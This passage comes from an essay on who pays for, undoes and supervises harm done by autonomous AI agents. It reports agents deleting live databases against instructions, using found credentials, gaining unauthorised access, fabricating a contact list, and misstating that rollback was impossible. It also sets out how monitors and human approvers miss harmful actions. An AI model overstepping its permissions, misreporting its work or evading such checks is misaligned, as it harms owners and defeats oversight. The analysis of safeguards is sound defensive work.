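Even if an investigation traces harm to an agent, the agent can't pay compensation, because it has no money and no legal standing. Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" only for people and institutions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website chatbot misinformed him about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

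California has written a similar principle into law. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that its system didn't cause the harm, and each of the four owners in the server example could try that defense.

Responsibility is simplest when one company fills several roles. In October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported actions that Claude had taken on real websites during testing or internal use. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic had built the model and was running the agent, so it was clearly responsible. The police had marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune, they objected that detecting and reporting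 it had taken two months, a delay they called "unacceptable". An identifier on the tip could have led them to Anthropic on the first day.

Responsibility is harder to assign in the Matplotlib case, where the owner and the providers were different parties. The owner gave the agent its own accounts and a public blog, and left it running for six days after the attack on Shambaugh. Owners choose what their agents may do, benefit from the work, and can switch them off. If they have to pay for the damage, they have a reason to read the transcripts. But an owner may be impossible to find or unable to pay. Most owners also can't predict how a model will behave, and the same instructions can produce different behavior with another model.

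A provider can change a model's behaviour for all its customers at once and can usually afford to compensate victims. That makes a good case for holding the provider liable when a flaw in the model causes the harm. The case is weaker when an owner has given an ordinary model careless instructions and unrestricted permissions that the provider never sees. The provider of an open-weight model may not even know that the agent exists.

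New European Union rules on product liability will strengthen claims against providers over products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The rules treat software as a product and make the manufacturer of a defective product liable without proof of negligence. A court can presume a defect or its effect if it is likely enough and the case is so technical that the victim would struggle to prove it. This could greatly help people harmed by agents whose logs only the provider can read. The rules exempt open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. They cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not damage to someone's reputation, so Shambaugh would have to find out whom to sue and then rely on defamation law.

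The third candidate is the website where agents meet. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects a site from liability for what others publish there. It would probably protect the company that hosted the attack on Shambaugh. It is less clear whether the law also protects a company whose own model wrote the text, because it covers only content that someone else provides.

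The party best placed to prevent a harm isn't always the one that caused it. Suppose the failure in the four-agent example costs $10,000. Each owner could limit its agent to 25 requests a second for $3,000, a total of $12,000. The server's operator could impose the same limit on everyone for $500. If the law divides the loss equally between the owners, each expects to pay $2,500 and has no reason to spend $3,000. If the operator bears the loss, it will spend the $500. This argument favours making website operators responsible for congestion. It doesn't help Shambaugh, because no server setting would have made the agent's owner read the blog post before it was published.

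Courts often look to technical standards when deciding whether someone took reasonable care, so standards can influence who is held responsible before any legislature acts. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which, according to Shapira and colleagues, prioritises agent identity, authorisation and security. An owner who ignored an established standard on identifiers would be easier to sue than one who had no standard to follow. However, NIST's standards are generally voluntary, and an owner who wants to stay anonymous will not adopt a standard on identifiers without some pressure.

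### Insuring what agents do

Insurance can compensate victims even when an agent's owner can't pay, but most insurers haven't decided whether they cover agents. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) find most of the risk in "silent coverage", which means cyber, professional and general liability policies written without agents in mind. Insurers therefore carry a risk they haven't priced, and some have started to add exclusions. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a different survey only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

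Trout and colleagues believe insurance that explicitly covers agents, with limits in the billions of dollars, is achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate. Several of them work for insurers, and Trout's company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, stands to gain from such a market. They still acknowledge the main obstacle, which is that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

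Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 owners of agents, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 claim. The insurer expects to pay $1 million a year. If three model providers split 80% of these owners equally, each serves about 267. A defect in one provider's model that led to claims from all 267 would cost the insurer $26.7 million at once, more than 26 times what it expects to pay in a year.

Insurers buy reinsurance against such years, and how much it pays can depend on attribution. If a reinsurer has promised to cover the cost of any single event above $5 million, it owes $21.7 million if the defect counts as one event, but nothing if each customer's loss is a separate event, because none comes near $5 million. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to define in advance what makes separate losses a single event. They also recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic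 report before settling a major claim, which would give owners a financial reason to keep logs.

Some of their advice would make attribution matter more to owners as well. They suggest that insurers exclude losses they can't yet bear, such as those caused by a failure at the company supplying the model. An owner with such a policy would be covered if their own careless instructions caused the damage, but not if the model was defective. These causes will often be hard to tell apart, and the failure-attribution tests aren't designed to separate them. They identify an agent and a step, but not whether the instructions or the model led the agent to take that step.

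## Undoing what agents have done, and stopping them

Even when an owner or insurer pays for an agent's mistake, someone has to repair what the agent changed. If the agent overwrote a file, the owner can restore a saved version. If it paid the wrong supplier, the owner can't erase the payment but can ask for a refund. A refund is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one. If the agent emailed a customer's medical record to a stranger, the owner can't reverse or offset the disclosure, because the stranger may already have read the record.

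Which of these applies can depend on how the system is set up. Deleting an email is permanent unless the software makes a copy first. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends sorting actions before an agent starts work and requiring explicit authorisation for any that nobody can compensate for.

### Sagas: a compensating action for every step

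The standard method for compensating actions comes from database research. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, dealt with database jobs that take hours or days. If such a job locks everything it uses until it finishes, it holds up everyone else. They split the job into smaller steps, T1 to Tn, each of which takes effect immediately, and paired the steps with compensating steps, C1, C2 and so on. Either every step succeeds, or the job fails after some step j and the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

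T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

Suppose an agent books a flight and then a hotel, but finds that no rental car is available. It cancels the bookings in reverse order, the hotel first and then the flight, because a later booking may depend on an earlier one. If the hotel discount came with the flight, for example, cancelling the flight first could change the price of the hotel room before the agent cancels it.

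A compensating step has to reverse only the agent's own change, because other people may have changed the same data since. If a flight had 60 reservations before the agent booked and ten other people have booked since, the total is now 71. The cancellation has to subtract one. Writing 60 back into the database would erase the other ten bookings.

Some compensating steps only partly undo the original action. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest following a mistaken letter with a second one that explains the error, and they acknowledge that there may be no way to compensate for firing a missile. A compensating step can also fail, leaving the system unable to finish the job or undo it. Garcia-Molina and Salem propose handling such failures by writing an alternative version of the step in advance or having a programmer repair the step by hand.

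### When other agents have already used the result

A saga lets other jobs see its unfinished results, but its compensating steps cover only its own actions. Suppose agent A mistakenly prices a $100 drill at $10. Agent B advertises that price. Agent C sees 40 orders and buys 40 more drills from the supplier. A can correct the price, but that doesn't withdraw the advertisement, cancel the orders or return the drills. B and C did their work correctly, so nothing in their logs would trigger a rollback. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* lists this among the complications of rollback, since undoing one agent's work may require coordination with other agents' actions.

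The amount of work to review can grow quickly. Suppose all the agents wake every 30 minutes, and each affected action leads to an average of 1.5 further actions in the next round. If someone notices the original mistake after four hours, eight rounds have passed, and the number of actions to review is:

1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + … + 1.5⁸ ≈ 75

| Detection delay | Rounds after the mistake | Actions to review |
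|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 5 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 13 |
| 4 hours | 8 | 75 |
| 8 hours | 16 | 1,969 |

Cutting the delay from four hours to two reduces the work by more than 80%, because most of the affected actions happen in the last few rounds. Not all 75 actions will need undoing, but someone has to check each one.

The owner should also stop the agents before starting the review. Otherwise the agents will take about 38 more actions during the half-hour ninth round, while a reviewer who spends five minutes on each action will get through only six.

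The growth can't continue for long, because after a day the formula gives about 850 million actions, far more than most groups of agents could carry out. If each action led to fewer than one other on average, the chain would die out, as a behaviour with an R below 1 does, and a slow response would matter much less.

In practice, detection can take much longer than four hours. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents, one of which went undetected for months.

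### Giving agents an undo button

Few systems offer any kind of undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Some of those mechanisms can only correct an agent's own memory, so even fewer can undo something in the outside world, such as a payment.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. GoEX, an early design, let the agent act and then let the user undo the action. For files, it kept earlier versions in Git. For databases, it could hold a change open until the user approved it, which guaranteed a clean undo but could keep other users waiting. Alternatively, a language model wrote a command to reverse the change, and GoEX first tried the command on a small imitation of the database.

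For online services, GoEX looked up a known reverse action or asked the model to propose one. It then recorded whether the reversal had worked, so that a wrong proposal should cause trouble only once. When an action could not be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX limited the damage by restricting which accounts the agent could use. Patil and colleagues presented the design but did not measure how often its reversals worked.

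Many later systems use checkpoints, which are saved copies of an agent's state. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its working environment together. It also keeps a record of the failed attempt, so the agent can use what it learned when it tries again.

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo what an agent has done outside the system. Suppose an agent pays a $500 invoice and then crashes. If its owner restores a checkpoint from before the payment, the agent has no record of having paid and may pay again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) studied rollback in five agent frameworks and found that, across quite different designs, the restored state didn't always match what the agent needed to continue safely.

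*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the saga method to agents. In a traditional saga, a programmer writes the steps in advance, but an agent chooses many of its steps as it goes. RAC therefore records each tool call in a log outside the model. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log and runs the compensating actions. Developers can specify pairs of actions, such as "book flight" and "cancel flight", or RAC can use a language model to find them.

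In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, while ordinary agents failed all three. *SagaLLM* (2025), an earlier system that tracks which steps depend on which, succeeded in one. With the stronger GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs.

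Perera and colleagues attribute the poorer results to hallucination. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and they had to repair SagaLLM's published code before testing it. Still, a stronger model didn't solve the problem. In a different test with the usual limits removed, SagaLLM kept making new plans and carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions.

RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for that tool. This is reasonable for a tool that reads a calendar. But if the tool sends email, RAC could count the rollback as complete even though the message has gone out.

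### Holding back what can't be undone

A system can instead delay an irreversible action until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a holiday and emails a confirmation. The Atomix system lets the reservations go through immediately because it can cancel them, but it holds the email and tells the agent that the message is queued. It sends the email once the bookings have succeeded and no earlier work on them is still in progress. If a booking fails, it cancels the others and discards the email.

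Mohammadi and colleagues compared this method with several others in two tests. In the first, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, and they counted how many of 30 customer-service tasks finished correctly without leaving unwanted effects. In the second, they cancelled 500 tasks whose emails should never have been sent.

| Method | Tasks finished cleanly | Unwanted emails sent |
|---|---|---|
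| Atomix | 57% | 0 of 500 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 53% | 200 of 500 |
| Saga-style compensation | 0–7% | 400 of 500 |
| No transaction system | 0–7% | 500 of 500 |

Checkpoints did about as well as Atomix on the first test, where the scores of 57% and 53% differ by only one task (17 versus 16). The researchers chose the 30% fault rate to strain the systems, so these scores don't predict everyday reliability. The difference is clearer in the second test, because a saga can respond only after an email has gone out. Two other methods also sent no unwanted emails once developers had written special code for email.

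Atomix depends on someone labelling each tool correctly. When the researchers gave the email tool the wrong label, 300 of the 500 unwanted messages went out. If a task has two irreversible actions, the first may also succeed and the second fail. The prototype covers only actions that pass through it and runs as a single program, so it doesn't coordinate agents across companies.

### Databases that agents deleted

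In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. According to Lemkin's posts on X, the agent deleted his live database although he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company announced automatic separation of test and live databases.

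A deletion in April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its data with Railway, a cloud host. The coding agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, assuming this would affect only the test environment.

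The volume held the live database. The deletion took about nine seconds, and PocketOS also lost access to the backups attached to the volume. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that three months of reservations were gone. Railway (2026) says the agent used a long-lived access token, valid for the whole account, that it had found on a developer's machine.

The disruption lasted about 30 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the data was restored "apparently in full", although early messages from Railway had suggested recovery was impossible. Once Crane reached Railway's chief executive, the company restored the data within 30 minutes. Railway had off-site copies for disasters such as a data centre failure, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Much of the 30 hours therefore seems to have been spent reaching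 someone who could find the copies and restore the data.

The agent deleted the volume through an older Railway programming interface that deleted volumes immediately. If it had used Railway's dashboard, Crane could have reversed the deletion himself within 48 hours. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older interface.

Another customer had lost a volume less than two weeks earlier. In the Railway support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee replied that deletions through this interface were immediate and permanent. Railway says it keeps disaster backups for all users, so the employee may have been too pessimistic.

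Other owners have been less fortunate. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a July case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* covers an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished season of a TV show, destroying months of work.

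Owners can find out whether their backups work by practising a recovery. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the recovery procedure and restoring the agent's settings and memory as well as its data. If an agent deletes a database because its notes wrongly list it as obsolete, and the owner restores only the database, the agent may delete it again at its next scheduled run.

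### Finding everything that has to stop

Closing a chat doesn't stop a standing agent. Scheduled jobs like OpenClaw's survive even a restart, and an agent may have started background scripts that run separately. Clearing a shared channel isn't enough either. At OpenAI, engineers wiped a message board and new agents rebuilt it.

Some agents keep running after their owners have forgotten them or left. Suppose a company has 500 employees, each with four agents, and 15% of them leave in a year. If nobody transfers or deletes their agents, 300 will still be running. If a heartbeat gives each agent a turn every half hour, and one turn in a thousand is a harmful mistake (the illustrative rate used earlier), they will make about 14 such mistakes a day. Any alerts may go to accounts that nobody reads.

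An orphaned agent can also do harm by following its instructions correctly. One that still reorders stock for a discontinued product will keep buying goods the company can't sell. When an employee leaves, the company should check for scheduled jobs and access tokens as well as the person's accounts. Tokens are especially useful for finding forgotten agents, because a service can often show which tokens are still in use.

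Revoking a token can stop an agent from using a service even if nobody knows which machine it runs on. But if other software uses the same token, that software will stop working too. Giving each agent its own token, limited to the services it needs, avoids this problem and reduces the damage the agent can do. The owner must also check whether the agent found or created other tokens, since revoking one leaves the rest valid.

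Owners can revoke only the access they control. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems run by one organisation, platforms where several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. In the drill example, a single company could pause all three agents. On a shared platform, the operator might be able to pause them. If the agents belong to three companies on the open web, A's owner can correct the price but has to ask the other two companies to stop their agents.

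### The harm of stopping halfway

Stopping an agent immediately can also cause damage. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe a job that withdraws money from one account in its first step and pays it into another in its third. If the job stops in between, the money is in neither account, and an audit won't find it. They suggest recording the money in the database as in transit, so that whoever deals with the interrupted job can see the missing amount and either finish the transfer or return the money.

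They also point out that a system can't recover from a crash that destroyed the code for the compensating steps. Similarly, the record of what an agent still has to do may exist only in its context, and may disappear if the owner kills the program without saving the transcript. An outside log like RAC's preserves it. Stopping one agent can also block others. In Atomix, an agent that hangs can keep others waiting for the same resource until a time limit expires.

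Whether an owner should stop an agent immediately depends on what it is doing. Summer Yue was right to kill the agent that was deleting her email, because every further step did more harm and stopping left no deletion half done. But if an owner kills a payroll agent that has paid 400 of 900 employees and later restarts it from the beginning, it may pay those 400 people twice. It is safer to pause the payroll agent after it has recorded one payment and before it starts the next.

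The agent that made a mistake is often a poor choice to repair it, because agents are more likely to make another mistake just after making one. If an agent is still doing harm, its owner should first cut off its access and save its log. A person, or a separate program with its own credentials, can then work backwards through the log to undo the agent's actions.

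## What supervision and technical limits can achieve

Repairing agents' mistakes is slow and sometimes impossible, so owners would rather catch them before they take effect. Having a person check every turn would require a large staff when many agents run at once. If 1,000 agents each wake every 30 minutes, they take 48,000 turns a day. At one minute per turn, checking them takes 800 hours, a full working day for 100 people. Approving each action separately would take even longer, since a turn can contain many actions.

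The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by over 30 countries, describes the same difficulty. According to Reid and colleagues' summary, agent failures pose distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to intervene, and interactions between agents add further risks.

### Four ways to spend a reviewer's time

Instead of approving every turn, a person can approve only risky actions, check a random sample afterwards, or respond to alerts from an automated monitor. The table compares the workload for the same 1,000 agents, assuming one action per turn and one minute per check.

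| What a person checks | Items a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 48,000 | 800 |
| Irreversible actions only | 384 | 6.4 |
| A random 1% of turns | 480 | 8 |
| Alerts from an automated monitor | about 230 | about 4 |

The second row uses the estimate in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible. Claude made that estimate from about a million actions, nearly half of them in software engineering, where people can undo most things. An agent that emails customers all day would need far more approvals. Someone also has to identify the irreversible actions correctly beforehand, which can be difficult. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, assumed it was only touching a test environment.

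Checking a sample works for faults that recur. At the illustrative error rate used earlier, the group makes 48 harmful mistakes a day, and a 1% sample has a 38% chance of including at least one of them in a day and a 91% chance over five days. But a mistake that happens only once has a 1% chance of being in the sample, and if it is, the reviewer sees it after the damage.

The last row uses error rates from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automated check that approves actions in place of the user. In tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At those rates, it would stop about 40 of the 48 daily mistakes and also block about 192 harmless actions, so only about one in six blocked actions would be a mistake.

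Few of these blocks need a person's attention, because the check gives the agent a reason for the refusal and the agent can try a safer route. Cursor reports that only about 7% of chats with its own automated reviewer are interrupted at all. When Anthropic's check failed, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Such mistakes could be a bigger problem for standing agents, whose owners may have written a vague instruction months earlier.

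All four methods can also miss failures caused by many actions combined if they check only one action at a time. When 25 agents each order a tenth of the same warehouse shortage, they order two and a half times the shortage in total, but a reviewer would approve every order because each looks sensible on its own. A person or a program has to monitor the total to detect this failure.

### What reviewers let through

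Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9%.

An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the 100 people who check every turn did as well as the average tester, they would stop about 7 of the day's 48 mistakes. Shorter shifts would help only a little, because even testers early in a session missed about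 five in six of the dangerous commands.

The automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so also requiring their approval for those would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. Anthropic also sells the product that this result favours. Its data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

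People do better when they expect trouble. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports 409,000 decisions from Alex Wauters's browser game, in which players had to approve or refuse an agent's commands under time pressure. About a third of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one threat in three. About 35% of players caught every threat, but many of them did so partly by blocking a lot of safe commands. The game's commands and players differed from those in Anthropic's study, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, a reviewer who sees a threat once a month is more like Anthropic's testers than the game's players.

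People might pay more attention if agents asked them to approve fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. But some of those rejections will reflect taste rather than safety concerns, and an agent can strongly influence a decision that it explains. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an agent that argued for one of two defensible choices, picked at random. The specialists went along with the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions. When they later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Neither option was wrong, so the trial measured deference rather than error. An owner who approves a plan for next month's purchases may be deferring in the same way.

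Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users supervise Claude Code differently from new ones. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share passes 40% after 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, without approving every action. This works for someone sitting at the computer, but not for the owner of an agent that starts running at 3 a.m., who can't interrupt it. The same study offers some reassurance. Heartbeat checks on the health of computer systems were among the most autonomous uses it found but also among the least risky, scoring 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk.

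Even the companies that make agents have trouble keeping up with them. Fortin's *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (2026) describes an internal study in which agents worked six hours for every hour their users worked. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half their working week.

Reid and colleagues suggest treating reviewers' attention as a limited resource. An organisation would set a maximum load per reviewer and slow or pause its less important agents when the queue exceeds that limit. It would also plant known errors among the agents' requests to measure how many the reviewers catch, which an approval rate doesn't measure. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent, and they should make some decisions themselves to keep their skills.

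### Limits that act without a person

Some technical limits work even when no one is supervising the agents. The least disruptive is to stagger their timers, which prevents sudden overloads and gives agents in a shared warehouse time to see each other's orders. Staggering causes a short delay, which is unacceptable only for jobs that must run at an exact time.

Reid and colleagues also propose a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on a market, so that people and other agents have time to respond. This could backfire if the delay also hid pending orders, because agents would then order the same stock again. To prevent this, the market would have to publish orders immediately and delay only their execution.

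Rate and spending caps limit runaway loops. A cap on each agent does little to limit a group, since 1,000 agents with a daily cap of $50 can still spend $50,000 a day. An owner can add a shared daily limit of $5,000, but then 100 busy agents can use it up and leave the other 900 with nothing. Reid and colleagues describe the same problem with a shared pool of credits for an online service. When the credits run out, the agents that used few of them stall along with the rest. An owner therefore needs both kinds of cap and perhaps a reserve for urgent work. Any cap will sometimes stop legitimate work on an unusually busy day.

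Automatic halts are useful when continuing is more dangerous than stopping. If Claude Code's check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. If it is running unattended, it shuts down instead, which can leave a job half done. Many organisations need a similar safeguard. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident.

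Halting a whole group needs a higher threshold. With the error rates used above, the check would block about five actions in each half-hour round of 1,000 agents, four of them harmless. If the owner paused the whole group whenever the check blocked 16 or more actions in one round, independent errors would cause a pause less than once a year. But if a shared flaw led 50 agents to attempt the same harmful action, the check would block about 40, and the group would stop. A harmless software update that confused every agent at once would also stop the group. In shared markets, Reid and colleagues advise hiding the exact trigger from participants so that their agents can't learn to stay just below it, but this also prevents honest owners from planning around the limit.

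Expiry dates limit how long forgotten agents keep running. The company in the earlier example had 300 agents whose owners had left within a year. If every agent stops after 30 days unless its owner renews it, an abandoned agent will run for another 15 days on average, and the company will have about 12 of them at any time. With 1,000 agents, owners would have to make about 33 renewals a day, and they may approve these without checking, as they do other requests. Shutting down an agent should also shut down any agents it started.

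Separate environments prevent agents from overwriting each other's files and keep tests away from live data. Someone has to configure each new tool to maintain the separation, and anything that requires internet access weakens it. At OpenAI, separated agents found each other through a single shared store of software packages.

Narrow permissions limit how much damage any mistake can do, but agents can get around them by asking other agents to act for them. An agent that isn't allowed to issue refunds can ask one that is, and the second may treat the request as an order from its owner. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. The remedy is to check who authorised each action just before taking it. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a purchasing agent negotiates for several days. Its owner lowers its spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 partway through, but the agent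 checked the limit only at the start and closes a deal above the new one.

The main drawback of narrow permissions is inconvenience, and users often remove them. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands skip approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

A mix of models reduces the chance that every agent fails in the same way, but different models still often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues, whose study Reid and colleagues cite, evaluated more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Mixing models also doesn't stop an error from spreading. In the AI Village in 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file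 with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents from different companies searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. An owner who mixes models must also test and maintain several of them, and coding agents from different products produced conflicting changes about twice as often as agents from the same product.

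### Who can impose them

A limit helps only if someone has the power to enforce it. Who has that power depends on which of three kinds of system, which Reid and colleagues call governance tiers, the agents run in. Under singular governance, the one organisation in charge can stagger timers, set a group-wide cap and pause everything. Under federated governance, such as a marketplace with common rules, each organisation controls its own agents, but the operator must set shared quotas and halts because a seller that voluntarily limited its own agents would lose out to sellers that didn't.

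In open environments, nobody can impose a common limit. Reid and colleagues see two main options for an organisation that still wants to take part. It can restrict its agent to a narrow job with few tools and treat every other agent as a possible attacker, or it can adopt voluntary standards and interact with agents that follow them too. A restricted agent will be less useful, and voluntary standards work only if enough others adopt them.

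Owners can easily misjudge which tier they are in. A shop that controls every agent it runs may think it has singular governance. But if customers send shopping agents to its website, the shop is also dealing with agents it can't pause or inspect.

The tiers help identify who has to act, but they don't show that the controls work. Reid and colleagues offer a selection of controls for organisations to consider but don't prescribe any. They conclude that none of these controls would have been a clean fix in the AI Village case.

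### Whether anyone tests groups before release

In a system card, a developer describes how it tested a model and what it found. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 records "overeager" behaviour, in which an agent takes more initiative than its user wanted, such as using login details it happened to find. Such findings are valuable, and the July incidents involved similar behaviour. But testers can make them by watching one agent, and they are little help in predicting how 1,000 copies would behave in the same market.

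Developers can test agents in groups. Anthropic has done so in its experiments with rival programmers and price-fixing sellers, and Andon Labs has run its vending contests on a series of new models. The contests are probably the nearest thing to a routine group test, though they involve only a few agents in one simulated business. A model does not have to pass either kind of test before its developer can sell it.

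In consultations up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that firms rarely connect their agents on purpose. Different employees' agents may still interact through shared documents, calendars and code. A firm is unlikely to test these agents together, because nobody designed them as a group.

Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in a closed environment and adding more as confidence grows. Testers should also cause faults deliberately, for example by corrupting one agent's output or making another unavailable, and see whether the group contains the problem or makes it worse. When several organisations are involved, they would have to test together. A company that can't arrange this can build imitations of the other agents, but the results then depend on its guesses about how those agents behave.

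The number of turns required is a serious obstacle to testing. A one-day trial of 1,000 agents provides 48,000 observations of single turns but only one observation of the group. If a harmful chain reaction occurs on 1% of days, testers need 299 trial days, or more than 14 million turns, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They would have to start again if a new model behaved differently, and the trial would cover only the agents they had included.

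### Bans, human approval and automatic limits

In 2025, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues argued that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits people have set. They argued that the risk to people grows as people hand over more control. The deleted databases and the attack on Hugging Face support that argument, since the agents involved could do far more than their tasks required. The argument applies less well to feedback loops. The two booksellers' programs could only change a price, so a ban on full autonomy would not have stopped them.

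In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents make human oversight harder and that long use of automation erodes the skills oversight requires. They still support human oversight, but want developers to take overseers' needs as seriously as the agent's abilities, and organisations to help overseers keep their skills.

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, would outlaw large swarms of agents. He has co-written a book on agents and supports using them in small groups, but thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten. He gives no calculation, but his number fits the figure above, because ten agents on half-hourly heartbeats take 480 turns a day, which is eight hours of work at one minute per turn.

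A ban would be hard to define. A rule against agents designed to cooperate would not have covered OpenAI's, which were meant to work alone, and a rule that counted every agent a company runs would also prohibit thousands of harmless inbox assistants. A limit per owner would not stop 1,000 people with one shopping agent each from destabilising the same market. A ban would also rule out useful work, including the swarm of about 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which Davenport himself calls an impressive accomplishment. The proposal is strongest for experiments like OpenAI's, in which one company starts thousands of capable agents at once and could easily start fewer.

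Many security specialists instead want people to approve less. Witts (2026), in *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*, quotes Francis deSousa of Google Cloud, who says that waiting for a person is too slow when an AI agent is attacking and that a breach can now take as little as 30 seconds. Such speed is a good reason for automatic defences, but an agent about to delete a customer's account can usually wait until morning for approval. Anthropic opposes any legal requirement that people approve every action, because it expects this to cause friction without necessarily improving safety. Its experiment with the testers supports that view. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

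*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable a model is. A developer can therefore give a very capable model little freedom, or let it read anything but require approval for every payment. If there are few payments, a reviewer has time to check each one properly.

Automatic limits can stop a run without anyone having to decide to, an advantage that better reviewers wouldn't provide. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had correctly traced the suspicious activity to the agents and their message board, but staff still let the run continue. A rule that stopped every agent as soon as one reached the forbidden internet would have ended the run weeks earlier. OpenAI would have had to accept that harmless connections would also stop the agents.
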